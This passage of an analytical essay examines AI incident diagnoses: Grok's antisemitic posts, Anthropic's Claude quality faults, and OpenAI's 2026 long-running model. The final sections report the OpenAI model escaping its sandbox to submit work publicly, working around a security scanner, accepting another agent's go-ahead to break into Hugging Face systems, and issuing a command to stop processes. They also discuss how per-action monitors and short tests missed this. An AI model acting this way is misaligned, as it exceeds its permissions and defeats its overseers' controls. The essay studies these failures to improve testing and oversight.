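The published prompt could plausibly have caused those posts. Wyatt Walls, an experienced chatbot tester quoted by Mowshowitz, noticed that a larger edit two days earlier had removed lines about being cautious with X posts and web search results. Grok was probably receiving both the published instructions and the retired ones during the worst 16 hours, and the two sets may have caused the posts together. xAI would have to run the retired instructions without the published ones to find out, and it has not reported doing so.

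It would also help to know how Grok behaved when the retired instructions were last in use. *xAI posts Grok's behind-the-scenes prompts* (2025) shows that at least one of them, which told Grok to be "extremely skeptical", was in the prompt xAI released in May. If all eleven instructions were once used together without producing antisemitic posts, they can't have been enough to cause the July posts on their own, and something in the model or the rest of the prompt must have changed since.

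### Training, provocation and intent

Many observers thought new instructions were not enough to cause the posts. Mowshowitz's default assumption was fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In *Will the real MechaHitler please stand up?*, Read repeated speculation that xAI had trained Grok on replies to Musk's public request for "divisive facts", though he noted that retraining is expensive. Talia Ringer, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, thought the update was probably the "soft launch" of a new model, according to *Musk's xAI scrubs inappropriate posts after Grok chatbot makes antisemitic comments*, carried by Value the Markets.

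The best evidence against a training change is that Grok seems to have produced antisemitic text only on its public account. Mowshowitz relayed reports that the private version, which users open in a separate tab, was unaffected, and xAI later wrote that all its other services were unaffected too. If the public and private versions shared a model, retraining it should have affected both. A new model launched only on the public account would also fit this pattern. xAI denied that the model had changed, and CBS News attributed the posts to the existing Grok 3, but outsiders cannot check which model produced them.

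Lim's letter also stated that "no alterations to model parameters, training data, or fine-tuning were involved". If true, this rules out a training change that week. House members had asked more broadly whether the posts reflected patterns already present in the model. An instruction to match a thread's tone can only bring out what a model has learned to write, so Grok's earlier training may have been just as necessary as the three lines. xAI's ablations can't show whether it was, because they held the model fixed. Outsiders can't determine this either, because xAI publishes its prompts but not its training data, as The Decoder noted in *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*.

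Musk first blamed users. According to PC Gamer's *Elon Musk claims Grok was manipulated into praising Hitler*, he said Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and later added that "a system prompt regression" had let people manipulate it. Mowshowitz assumed that many of the examples in circulation were cherry-picked and engineered, and warned that a post can contain invisible instructions that don't appear in a screenshot. But Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) mentions Nazi references that nobody had asked for.

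Provocation is also constant on X, so it doesn't explain why Grok posted antisemitic replies on that particular day. xAI was well placed to separate the users' contribution from its own. After deleting the retired instructions, it simulated the posts and threads that had triggered the bad replies, and wrote that its tests confirmed the problem was resolved. If the same threads no longer produced such replies, provocation alone was not enough to cause them. xAI again published no figures for how often the bad replies occurred.

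The published changes to Grok's instructions were deliberate, though other changes that loosened it may not have been. The published changes followed Musk's public complaints that Grok was repeating the views of "legacy media". The New York Times measured the effect of such changes by putting Grok's past prompts into the model and asking it 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. By 11 July, answers to more than half of the questions had moved to the right and about a third had moved to the left, according to the passage quoted in FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025).

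The Times experiment is outside evidence that prompt edits could shift Grok's politics, though unevenly. It did not reproduce the July posts, because it used survey questions, which are very different from a hostile thread on X. It is also not evidence that anyone wanted those posts. Grok generated replies stating that Musk had relaxed its filters, but a chatbot's statements about how its developer has changed it are unreliable. Mowshowitz, a harsh critic of xAI, believes Musk would have prevented the posts if he had foreseen them.

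A week later, Grok 4 showed a similar symptom with a different cause. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web, found jokes about the July posts and gave the Hitler nickname as its own. xAI, quoted by Willison, explained that the model had no surname and so searched for one. Someone judging by the symptom alone might have concluded that the first repair had failed.

### Why no test caught the change

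xAI's account is much thinner on this question. It described two stages of testing. The company first evaluates a new language model by itself, for "raw intelligence and general hygiene". It then connects the model to the @grok account and tests the whole system, including the system prompt and tools, against "the distribution of personas on X". Red teaming is part of this second stage.

xAI never said whether the update of 7 July went through the second stage, which, as described, is the right kind of test for this failure. If engineers treated the update as routine code and skipped the behavioural tests, the fault lay in the release process. If they ran the tests in a copy of the system that did not add the retired instructions, the fault was an environment mismatch. If the instructions were present and Grok still passed, the tests had a coverage gap or a poor scorer. Better test prompts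 would help only in the last case.

Rarity probably does not explain why testing missed the behaviour, since Grok often repeated a single trope and staff noticed quickly. xAI observed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July but left the account running until mid-afternoon, at least three hours later.

An incident two months earlier should have drawn attention to the release process. In May 2025, Grok began posting about "white genocide" in South Africa, which xAI blamed on an "unauthorized modification" of the system prompt on 14 May, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025). In 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About White Genocide*, Mark Riedl of Georgia Tech said that if a prompt change was responsible, xAI had deployed it without sufficient testing. xAI promised to prevent anyone from changing the prompt without review, but it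 said the July instructions came in through other code, so a review of prompt edits might not have caught them.

Members of Congress asked xAI whether tests before the May and July updates had shown any warning signs and, if so, why it had released the updates anyway. In her August reply to a separate group of lawmakers, Lim said that xAI conducts "extensive evaluations" before any update. She called the incident "a bug, plain and simple" and said it "deviated sharply" from the company's rigorous processes. Jewish Insider reports no explanation of how the update got past those evaluations. Independent evidence is scarce because xAI released Grok 4 the week of the incident without a system card (Fortune, 2025).

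xAI said that it had added monitoring and new pre-release processes, without describing either. In its risk management framework of August 2025, it cited the public's use of Grok on X as an example of evaluation in real-world conditions. Public use did reveal the July failure, but only after Grok had posted the replies. xAI's framework of June 2026 requires a full risk assessment of its frontier models at least once a year, and says that the company "may" run smaller evaluations at certain trigger points in between.

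No official body appears to have published a finding on the cause of the July posts. French police searched X's Paris offices in February 2026 as part of an investigation that covers Holocaust denial by Grok, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026). The European Commission is also investigating Grok, but *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) discusses that case as one about sexualised images of real people, including children.

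## Degraded answers from Claude in 2025 and Claude Code in 2026

xAI traced Grok's antisemitic posts to code outside the language model. Anthropic came to a similar conclusion twice, in September 2025 and April 2026, after users of its model Claude had complained for weeks that it was getting worse. Each time, the company found three separate faults and located all of them in the software around the model. The vagueness of the symptom made these cases hard to diagnose. Anyone can recognise praise of Hitler, but a slightly worse answer to a programming question looks much like an ordinary bad answer.

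In April 2024, Jason Clinton of Anthropic answered earlier complaints of this kind by saying that every server loaded the same unchanging model file and ran "exactly the same software" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He could see no way for the quality to drift. An unchanged file is good evidence that nobody has retrained or replaced the model, but it is weak evidence that the servers are running it correctly, and the faults of 2025 turned out to be in how the servers ran the model.

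### Three faults in August 2025

Anthropic runs Claude on Amazon's Trainium chips, Nvidia's GPUs and Google's TPUs. Customers reach it through Anthropic's own service or Amazon's and Google's cloud platforms. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the answers are supposed to be equally good everywhere, so engineers have to check each software change on every platform.

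On 5 August, a routing error began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to the wrong servers. Anthropic had set up these servers for a forthcoming feature that would let the model take in a million tokens (words or parts of words) at once. At first the error affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread requests across its servers made the problem much worse, and the share of misrouted requests peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August.

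Some users were affected far more than others because the routing was "sticky", so someone whose first message reached the wrong server would probably have the next ones sent there too. About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, which does not mean that 30% of answers were bad. Even without sticky routing, if 0.8% of messages were misrouted, a person who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong server.

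Anthropic did not explain why answers to short inputs were worse on servers built for long ones. A commenter in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), a discussion on the programmers' forum Hacker News, guessed that these servers might compress or discard some of the information the model stores about the text.

The second fault was a misconfiguration of the TPU servers on 25 August. It occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. An answer to a question in English might have a Thai greeting in the middle, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic's two Opus models produced corrupted output until 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September.

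The remaining fault was in a compiler, the program that translates engineers' code into instructions for a chip. Claude writes by calculating a probability for every possible next token and drawing one at random. To avoid nonsense, the software first discards the least likely tokens, usually keeping just enough of the most likely ones to make up 99% or 99.9% of the total probability. Sorting the probabilities is difficult because the model is spread over dozens of chips. So on TPUs, Anthropic used a shortcut called approximate top-k, which finds the most likely tokens quickly but can make small errors among the unlikely ones. A bug in the compiler sometimes made the shortcut return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most likely token. If the model gives "Paris" a 95% chance of being the next word and the software drops it, the next word has to come from the other 5%.

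### The workaround that hid a bug

Anthropic had seen a similar symptom in December 2024, when its TPU software sometimes dropped the most likely token at "temperature zero", a setting at which the model should always choose that token. Engineers added a workaround and later traced the problem to rounding. The model calculated its probabilities in a 16-bit number format, but the compiler converted some steps to a more precise 32-bit format. Probabilities of 0.4005 and 0.4010, for example, both become roughly 0.4004 in the 16-bit format but remain distinct in the 32-bit one. Two steps could therefore rank different tokens first, and the most likely token could be dropped.

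In August 2025, engineers rewrote this code to fix the rounding. They removed the workaround because they thought they had fixed the cause. But for about eight months the workaround had also been hiding the bug in approximate top-k. Like OpenAI's quick fix for GPT-4o's flattery, the workaround was misleading because it worked, so nobody had a reason to suspect a second fault.

The exposed bug was hard to isolate. It appeared only with certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests that the chips process together). It also depended on which operations ran just before or after it, and on whether the engineers had switched on their debugging tools. The same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Anthropic finally wrote a short program that reproduced the bug, but the program gave correct results on an ordinary processor.

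The strength of the evidence varies by model. Anthropic confirmed the compiler bug in Claude Haiku 3.5. For Opus 3, it relied on user reports that were consistent with the bug. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 despite an extensive search, but reversed the change there as a precaution. Anthropic also expanded its public diagnosis. *Model output quality* (2025), the log on its status page, listed two resolved issues on 9 September and added Opus 3 to the second three days later. The post-mortem gives precise figures for how many requests went to the wrong servers, but does not measure how much worse the answers were.

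### Why the evaluations missed the faults

Anthropic normally checks changes with benchmarks, safety evaluations and performance measurements. Engineers also try the system themselves and release changes to a small "canary" group first. None of this caught the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, as the company said, and partly because Anthropic had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations.

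If an evaluation of 1,000 tasks had gone through the live system in the first three weeks of the routing error, about eight tasks would have reached the wrong servers. Even if Claude had failed all eight and would otherwise have passed them, its score would have fallen by only 0.8 percentage points, which is easy to mistake for chance.

The same dilution affects complaints. Suppose users normally give a thumbs-down to 2% of answers, but to 10% of answers from the wrong servers. With 0.8% of requests misrouted, the overall rate rises only to 2.06%. With 16% misrouted, it reaches 3.28%, which somebody would probably notice. An engineer who already suspected the servers could compare the two groups and see 10% against 2% from the first day. Anthropic acknowledged that it had no clear way to connect complaints with its recent changes. When complaints jumped on 29 August, staff did not immediately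 link them to that day's load-balancing change, which seemed routine.

Anthropic's privacy controls also slowed the search. In the passage quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic explains that these controls limit when engineers can look at users' conversations, particularly those that users have not submitted as feedback. The controls protect users, but engineers could not freely sample bad answers to look for what the answers had in common. Instead, the engineers depended on users to report problems.

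Some critics thought that Anthropic was relying on the wrong kind of test to fix the problem. In InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the programmer Mike Hearn remarks on the apparent lack of unit tests, which are small automatic checks on individual pieces of code. He noticed that Anthropic's test for the compiler bug only printed its results. A unit test could run approximate and exact top-k on the same probabilities and fail whenever the two methods gave different most likely tokens. It would need neither a language model nor a grader, and Claude's ability to recover from mistakes could not hide the error. But a test that runs the code in isolation might well miss a bug that depends on neighbouring operations and batch size. Anthropic eventually avoided the problem by switching to exact top-k, which is slightly less efficient.

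### Three changes in March and April 2026

The second episode concerned the harness, the software that turns Claude into a programming assistant. The harness supplies the system prompt and tools, and controls how much of the earlier conversation is sent back to the model. Anthropic confirmed early on that its API, which other companies' programs use to access Claude, was unaffected. That narrowed the search to the harness, which Claude Code shares in part with the Claude Agent SDK and Claude Cowork.

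On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default "reasoning effort", which governs how long the model thinks before it acts, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. The change wasn't really a failure of testing, because Anthropic had found in its internal evaluations that medium effort gave "slightly lower intelligence" with much less delay on most tasks, and it judged the exchange worthwhile. Users disagreed, but most stayed on medium even though the company announced the change in a dialog box and later made the setting more visible. One user, replying on Hacker News to Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, had not noticed the new default until the quality of the output "nosedived". Anthropic restored high effort on 7 April.

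Anthropic didn't need an experiment to isolate this cause, because it knew when it had made the change and what its own tests had shown. How much users cared remained unclear. An average over many tasks may also have understated the harm to people with the hardest tasks, who had the most to lose from shorter thinking.

The deletion bug of 26 March removed reasoning that Anthropic meant to keep. Claude's reasoning normally stays in the conversation so that the model can see later why it made a particular edit. Anthropic wanted to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. By then the servers would have dropped their saved copy of the conversation and would have to process it all again, so a shorter conversation would be quicker and cheaper to resume. Because of the bug, the program went on clearing the reasoning at every later turn and kept only the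 latest block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning behind the current step was deleted. Claude kept working but gradually lost track of why it was doing what it did.

This bug could also explain a second complaint, that people were using up their allowances unusually fast. Each deletion changed the conversation, so the servers could not reuse their saved copy and had to process more of the text again. Lower effort should have had the opposite effect, because a model that thinks less uses fewer tokens. The complaints were therefore evidence of some other cause, but not necessarily the bug alone, since Anthropic had also tightened its limits at peak hours. Anthropic says only that it believes the bug was responsible.

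### How two experiments hid the deletion bug

The bug had got past human and automated code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests and Anthropic's own staff, who use Claude Code constantly. Two unrelated experiments then made it harder for engineers to reproduce the complaints. One was a staff-only trial, run on the servers, of a new way of queuing messages. The other was the display change, which hid the bug in most command-line sessions even when staff tested public builds.

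Failing to reproduce the bug was very weak evidence against it. For example, if one session in five sits idle for over an hour, and the display change hides the bug in nine of every ten sessions, only one session in 50 would show the bug. An engineer who tried ten ordinary sessions would then have an 82% chance of missing it. Anthropic took more than a week to find and confirm the cause.

If the display change did the same in customers' sessions, the bug might account for fewer of the complaints than its prominence in the post-mortem suggests. Anthropic has not said whether it did, or how many sessions lost their reasoning.

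Anthropic also tested whether an AI reviewer could have caught the bug. It gave its Code Review tool the faulty code and the other code needed to understand it. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug, and Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging for future reviews, but Anthropic released Opus 4.7 three weeks after the bug had gone out. The company does not report how often such a reviewer raises false alarms, and people will soon ignore a reviewer that raises too many.

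### The length instruction and the 3% drop

On 16 April, Anthropic released Opus 4.7, a wordier model than its predecessor, and added a system prompt instruction to "keep text between tool calls to ≤25 words" and final answers to 100 words or fewer unless the task needed more. Several weeks of internal testing had missed a 3% drop in both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, which a later ablation revealed with a broader set of evaluations. Anthropic withdrew the instruction on 20 April.

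The ablation is the most direct experimental evidence in either post-mortem, though there are reasons for caution. Anthropic does not say how many evaluations it ran. If it ran 20 and the instruction had no effect, there would be a 64% chance that at least one showed a drop at the usual 5% significance level. The same drop in two models makes chance a less likely explanation, but the two results are not fully independent if they come from the same tasks. Anthropic also says that the instruction reduced quality "in combination with other prompt changes", and gives no separate figures for those changes. Withdrawing the instruction was an easy decision, since shorter answers were hardly worth even a small loss of quality.

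A loss of this size is almost impossible to detect from outside. Marginlab, an independent tracker, runs Claude Code on 50 programming tasks a day. According to *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift*, a change must reach about 13.8 percentage points to be statistically significant with 50 tasks, 4.8 points with 350, and 2.3 points with 1,400. Marginlab needs four weeks to run 1,400 tasks, but the length instruction lasted four days.

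### Overlapping faults and what complaints can show

In both episodes, the faults reached different users at different times, and the combined result looked like a general decline. Early reports were hard to tell from normal variation in feedback. Such complaints also often turn out to be unfounded, which is why Willison (2025) called it notable when Anthropic admitted to the corrupted Opus answers in August 2025.

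Overlapping faults can also make a correct repair look like a failure. Anthropic withdrew the faulty Opus software on 28 August 2025, and a day later the load-balancing change began sending many more Sonnet requests to the wrong servers. In April 2026, Anthropic restored high effort three days before it fixed the deletion bug. Anyone who judged the effort change by that week's complaints might have concluded that effort had never been the problem.

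A known cause can stop people from looking for another. In early April, while the deletion bug was still active, Cherny answered a user who had analysed months of session logs. He pointed to two deliberate changes, the lower default effort setting and an earlier switch to "adaptive thinking", in which the model decides how long to think. Both were plausible causes, and Anthropic had "evaluated both carefully". But another user soon replied that Claude was rushing to finish its work even at high effort, which the lower default could not explain. Cherny asked for reports from the affected sessions to see whether there was a fault or just ordinary variation, and someone posted five.

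The content of a complaint therefore matters more than its tone, and perhaps more than the number of people who make it. "Claude feels stupid today" fits almost any explanation, but a Thai word in an English answer rules out ordinary variation, and a decline at high effort means the lower default effort setting can't be the only cause. Anthropic said that users who submitted feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples made it possible to find the 2026 faults.

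Measurements can be vague too. The Fortune article *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code's monthlong decline* (Nolan, 2026) cites the security firm Veracode, which reported that Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, against 51% for the older Opus 4.1. That comparison between two models provides almost no evidence about a decline in March. Dave Kennedy, who runs the security firm TrustedSec, reported a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code, far larger than Anthropic's 3%. His figure combined defects, security issues and task completion, while Anthropic's came from one evaluation of one change, so the two can't be compared directly.

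The dates in the second post-mortem allow a simple check of Anthropic's account. By 10 April the company had restored high effort and fixed the deletion bug, and it did not add the length instruction until 16 April. If the three changes explain the complaints, users with an up-to-date version, at least, should have complained less from 11 to 15 April. If complaints continued at the same rate, something else was probably wrong, or users had come to expect bad answers and were noticing them more. Anthropic has not published the daily complaint numbers.

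### Would the remedies of 2025 have caught the faults of 2026?

After the first episode, Anthropic promised evaluations that could better distinguish working software from broken software, continuous quality evaluations on its live systems, and better tools for investigating user feedback. These were sensible responses to server faults, but in 2026 the servers were working properly and the faults were in Claude Code. An evaluation that sent its tasks straight to the live API would therefore have passed throughout March and April. To catch the faults, Anthropic would have had to run its evaluations through the same public version of Claude Code that customers used, with the same prompt and settings.

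Even that would probably have missed the deletion bug. Most coding evaluations start a fresh session and run it to the end without a break, but this bug appeared only after an hour's pause followed by several more turns. Engineers could imitate the pause by moving the program's clock forward, but only if they thought to test it. Anthropic called stale sessions a "corner case", but they can be routine for some customers. Willison (2026) had 11 open when he read the post-mortem, and estimated that he spent more time in old sessions than in new ones.

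More sensitive evaluations could have caught the length instruction, and a broader set eventually did. The promise made little difference in this case because Anthropic ran that broader set only after the release. Existing tests had already detected the loss in quality from the effort change, so better tests were not needed there. A trial of whether users would accept slightly worse work in return for speed might have helped.

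The promised feedback tools are harder to judge. Anthropic began investigating in early March, and user reports led it to the causes, but it did not withdraw the last of the three changes until 20 April. It could act faster when a fault was easier to find. In a Hacker News thread, a member of the Claude Code team said that a separate harness fault introduced on 26 January 2026 had lasted two days.

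The new remedies fit the 2026 faults more closely. Anthropic said more of its staff would use the exact public build, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt. It also promised longer trial periods and gradual rollouts for any change that might trade quality for something else. That last rule depends on someone recognising the trade-off beforehand. The engineers who wrote the code to clear old reasoning saw it as an efficiency improvement, so they might not have applied the rule to it.

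### Did Anthropic weaken Claude to save computing power?

Many users suspected that Anthropic was short of computing power and had quietly made Claude worse to conserve it. The blog post *Anthropic finally admits the Claude quality degradation, weeks too late* (2025) pointed out that the first decline overlapped with new usage limits, and challenged the company to publish the share of requests it had misrouted and the exact dates. Eight days later, Anthropic published routing percentages and dates, and stated that it never reduces quality "due to demand, time of day, or server load".

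The details of the 2025 faults mostly support the denial. Inserting Thai words into English answers saves no computing power, and degrading 0.8% of one model's requests would save very little. Still, Anthropic damaged quality by accident while trying to make Claude run faster. The corrupted output came from a speed optimisation, and approximate top-k was another. A notice from late August, copied in IsDown's *Outage in Anthropic* (2025), says that Anthropic often changes its systems to improve "efficiency and throughput" and always intends to keep the quality the same.

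The 2026 case is less clear. Anthropic again denied intentionally degrading its models, but the lower effort setting and the length instruction were both deliberate trade-offs, and the company knew that lower effort would make answers slightly worse. The denial holds if "models" means only the trained models, though that distinction hardly matters to someone using Claude Code. Anthropic did tell users about the effort change when it made it, which counts against the idea that it secretly reduced quality.

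Anthropic's motive is harder to settle, because the changes of 2026 stood to benefit both the company and its customers. Two of the three reduced the number of tokens that Claude processed or wrote, and the third would have done so without the deletion bug. Anthropic said it wanted to shorten waits and deduct less from users' allowances, but fewer tokens also mean less computing for Anthropic. The company told Fortune that demand had "stretched" its infrastructure, particularly at peak hours, and Nolan reports that it had suffered outages and introduced tighter limits at busy times.

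One commenter quoted in InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) thought that "latency" was a convenient excuse for clearing idle sessions to cut costs. Cherny said that a user who came back to a session with 900,000 tokens could use up a large part of their allowance on the next message. Preventing this helps the user, but it may also have saved Anthropic money. Investigators can remove lines from a prompt to see how an instruction affects the answers, but to learn why the company added it, they would need the internal discussions from before the change.

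The user who had analysed the session logs made a stronger accusation, that Anthropic varied the amount of thinking according to how busy its servers were. Outsiders can test this, unlike a claim about motive, by running the same tasks at busy and quiet hours with the version and effort setting fixed. Someone else in the thread complained of poor work at maximum effort at about 3 a.m. UTC, which they said was as far from peak hours as possible. That is evidence against the accusation, but a single bad session isn't enough to settle the matter.

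Critics have also raised points that the post-mortem doesn't address. It omits adaptive thinking, which Cherny had named as one of two changes that would have affected how deeply Claude thought. Some users reported the same decline when using Claude through other companies' tools, which changes to Claude Code can't explain. InfoQ relays a complaint that Claude Code uses the smaller Haiku model for some work more often than people expect, and shows this only in detailed logs. A person watching the screen may notice and correct the poorer work, but an automated process can carry the error through several more tasks before anyone sees it.

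Another user claimed that the prompt still contained instructions to be brief after Anthropic had announced their removal, and built a script to counteract them. InfoQ takes the improvement that followed as support for Anthropic's diagnosis. But the script countered five separate habits at once, so its success can't show that the length instruction caused any of them.

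## OpenAI's long-running internal model of 2026

Claude Code's deletion bug appeared only in sessions unlike those in most coding evaluations. OpenAI had a related problem in 2026 with a model that could work unattended for very long periods, but the unwanted behaviour came from the model itself rather than from a fault in the surrounding software.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an unreleased model that had recently disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, a well-known problem in geometry. During limited, monitored use inside the company, the model took unwanted actions that the existing evaluations had not captured. OpenAI paused access, worked on the model and its safeguards, and then let some staff use it again.

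### What the model did

OpenAI runs its models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that restricts what they can reach. Earlier models that hit a restriction stopped and went back to the user. The new model often kept trying, and sometimes it looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

In one case, the model found a real improvement while working on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public benchmark in which entrants try to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post results only to Slack, but the benchmark's instructions are to submit publicly on GitHub. After about an hour, the model found a way past the sandbox and submitted its work there. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen it, and six successive record entries cite it.

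In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the same problem. When a security scanner blocked the attempt, the model worked around the scanner and told the user it was doing so.

### How a short test misses a long task's failures

OpenAI's explanation is that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may not show what a persistent model will do. Many of its safety controls also judged actions one at a time, but during a long run, every step can look acceptable while the whole sequence leads to something the user would not have approved.

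The simplest reason a short test can miss a failure is that a longer run has more chances to go wrong. If every step carries a 0.1% risk of a violation, a 20-step test has a 2% chance of showing one and a 2,000-step run has an 86% chance. Short tests would still be informative in this case, because a thousand of them would contain 20,000 steps and about 20 violations, which is enough to estimate the risk of a longer run.

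That estimate would be far too low if the risk per step rises during a run, perhaps because the model has failed repeatedly or lost track of its instructions. Short runs would then leave a coverage gap at the late steps, however many were done. Longer tests could cover those steps, but they would still need a scorer that judges the whole run, because one that checks each action separately would pass a harmful sequence of individually acceptable steps.

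OpenAI could measure how much the length of a run matters by stopping the same tasks after ten minutes, an hour and a day, and comparing the violations per step. It has not published such a comparison, so its diagnosis is plausible but untested.

Some warning signs may have been visible in short tests. OpenAI writes that earlier models on the NanoGPT task "did not manage to find vulnerabilities", which suggests that some of them had looked for vulnerabilities. Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems* that a model searching for a way out of its sandbox is already a serious problem, even if it fails. A test that counted attempts as well as successes might have revealed the problem before any model was persistent enough to succeed.

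Later tests support this. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI wrote evaluations that begin just after the model has met a barrier, such as a denied login, instead of running the long task that leads up to it. At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol, the model before Astra, tried to get around the barrier in 64% of runs, and Astra did so in 19%. Short tests can therefore reveal persistence if their designers know which moment to start from. But these tests can't show how often a model reaches such a moment in ordinary work, or what it does after being blocked many times.

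### Training, conflicting instructions and forgetting

The length of the tests might explain why OpenAI missed the behaviour, but not why the model behaved that way. Earlier models gave up on the public submission when they worked on the same benchmark, so something about the new model, probably its training, must have made a difference. OpenAI had designed it to keep going, so a new disposition to persist is the obvious explanation. But the new model was also more capable, and the earlier models may have given up only because they couldn't find a way to make the submission.

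Another incident provides more evidence about training. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks escaped their isolated environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An internal research model was mainly responsible. OpenAI has not said whether it was the same model that had disproved the conjecture.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that attempts to probe forbidden parts of the environment became more common during a training run that contributed to this research model. Training then reinforced these attempts, which OpenAI says "may have contributed" to the model's later behaviour. The rise fits a disposition learned in training, although growing ability could also have caused some of it.

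The same investigation suggests that difficulty matters as well as length. Before the incident, OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks in the cybersecurity evaluation. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the models discussed with one another on an improvised message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a previously solved one. But models also work longest on tasks they can't solve, which makes the effects of difficulty and length hard to separate. Testing models on short impossible tasks and long solvable ones would help separate them, and a test set made only of long solvable tasks might miss the problem.

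Conflicting instructions are a good explanation for part of the NanoGPT case. The benchmark asked for a public submission, so the model had a reason to attempt one. The conflict doesn't explain why the model bypassed a technical barrier to submit, and OpenAI mentions no such conflict in the private solutions case. An ablation that removed the request for a public submission would show how much the conflict contributed.

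Forgetting is plausible because a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. When a long session fills the window, the software has to shorten the record. According to OpenAI's model announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, the usual method has been "compaction", which replaces earlier work with a summary. An instruction that the summary leaves out may be lost. OpenAI has not said that this happened in either case, but it found that its models were worse at remembering instructions in long runs.

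The scanner case is hard to explain as forgetting, because the model wrote that it was getting around the block. Mowshowitz has "a hard time believing" that the real problem was a model forgetting it shouldn't escape sandboxes, and thinks its goals were overriding its instructions. Tests of Astra by the UK's AI Security Institute also show that a model can consider a restriction and still break it. In a set of runs chosen because they were more likely to produce violations, Astra considered the limits of its task every time but often exceeded them anyway.

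During the Hugging Face incident, an agent (a copy of the model working on its own task) reasoned that it should not harm real systems, and paused. It continued after another agent posted a go-ahead. OpenAI writes that the agent "forgot its initial qualms". But in its written reasoning, the agent welcomed the message as an authorisation, so it may instead have remembered the rule and accepted permission from an agent that had no right to give it.

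### What a successful fix shows about the cause

OpenAI trained the long-running model to remember instructions better, and reports that it then "remained aligned through longer rollouts" (longer runs). An improvement after a deliberate change is better evidence that forgetting caused bad behaviour than a correlation between the two would be. If the training affected only the model's memory, forgetting must have contributed to at least some of the violations.

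However, rewarding a model for acting on an instruction from hours earlier also rewards it for obeying and gives it practice at long tasks. Either could have improved its behaviour without any change in memory. To separate these effects, OpenAI could train another copy for just as long on similar tasks that reward obedience but keep the instructions in view throughout. If that copy improved as much, better memory probably did not cause the first copy's improvement.

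OpenAI could test whether forgetting caused the violations by repeating the original instructions at intervals during a run, which would take fewer resources than changing the model. If violations fell sharply compared with runs without reminders, forgetting would be a likely cause. OpenAI could also stop a run at the moment of a violation and ask a copy of the model what its restrictions were. If the copy could state the broken rule in 60 of 100 cases, perfect memory would have prevented at most about 40 of the violations.

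OpenAI's tests of workplace tasks provide some evidence of how much an instruction helps when the model has it. GPT-5.6 Sol caused unintended harm, such as an unauthorised purchase, in 18.8% of runs. The rate fell to 8.0% when the model also had a written policy on when to ask the user for approval. Losing such an instruction could therefore do damage, but the model sometimes caused harm even when it had the policy.

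The memory training may therefore have worked without removing the main cause. A model may push past obstacles less often when it remembers that it shouldn't, but still be inclined to do so. Mowshowitz's central complaint about the repairs is that they do not remove "the motivation to try". OpenAI has published no figures for how much longer the model stayed aligned, so it is hard to know how much of the problem the training solved.

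### New tests and replays

OpenAI turned the failures it had seen into new adversarial evaluations and found that as the model improved on them, it also behaved more safely in real use. This suggests that the evaluation scores reflect behaviour outside testing. The evidence would be stronger if OpenAI had said whether it trained the model on the same cases, because a model can learn those cases without becoming much safer elsewhere.

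OpenAI also built a monitor that follows the whole run rather than single actions, and can pause the session and alert the user. To test the monitor, OpenAI replayed a small set of past cases in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught "considerably more" of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged those they missed to be low-severity.

OpenAI cautions in a footnote that the model will not necessarily repeat the same action in a replay, because its behaviour is partly random and the reconstruction is imperfect. If the misbehaviour recurs in 30% of attempts, for example, three replays will all miss it by chance about a third of the time. OpenAI has measured how accurate replay is for ordinary conversations, but these are far easier to reconstruct than a long run with live tools.

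The judgement of severity is also debatable. In one of the missed cases, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out before doing anything, but that doesn't show that another attempt would also fail.

By 20 July, several weeks after it had begun restoring access, OpenAI had seen no "serious" circumvention of its safeguards. It had changed the training, the monitoring and what users could see, so this result can't show which change mattered. Better supervision may also reduce a model's misbehaviour without making the model any less inclined to misbehave.

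### Can known failures reveal the next one?

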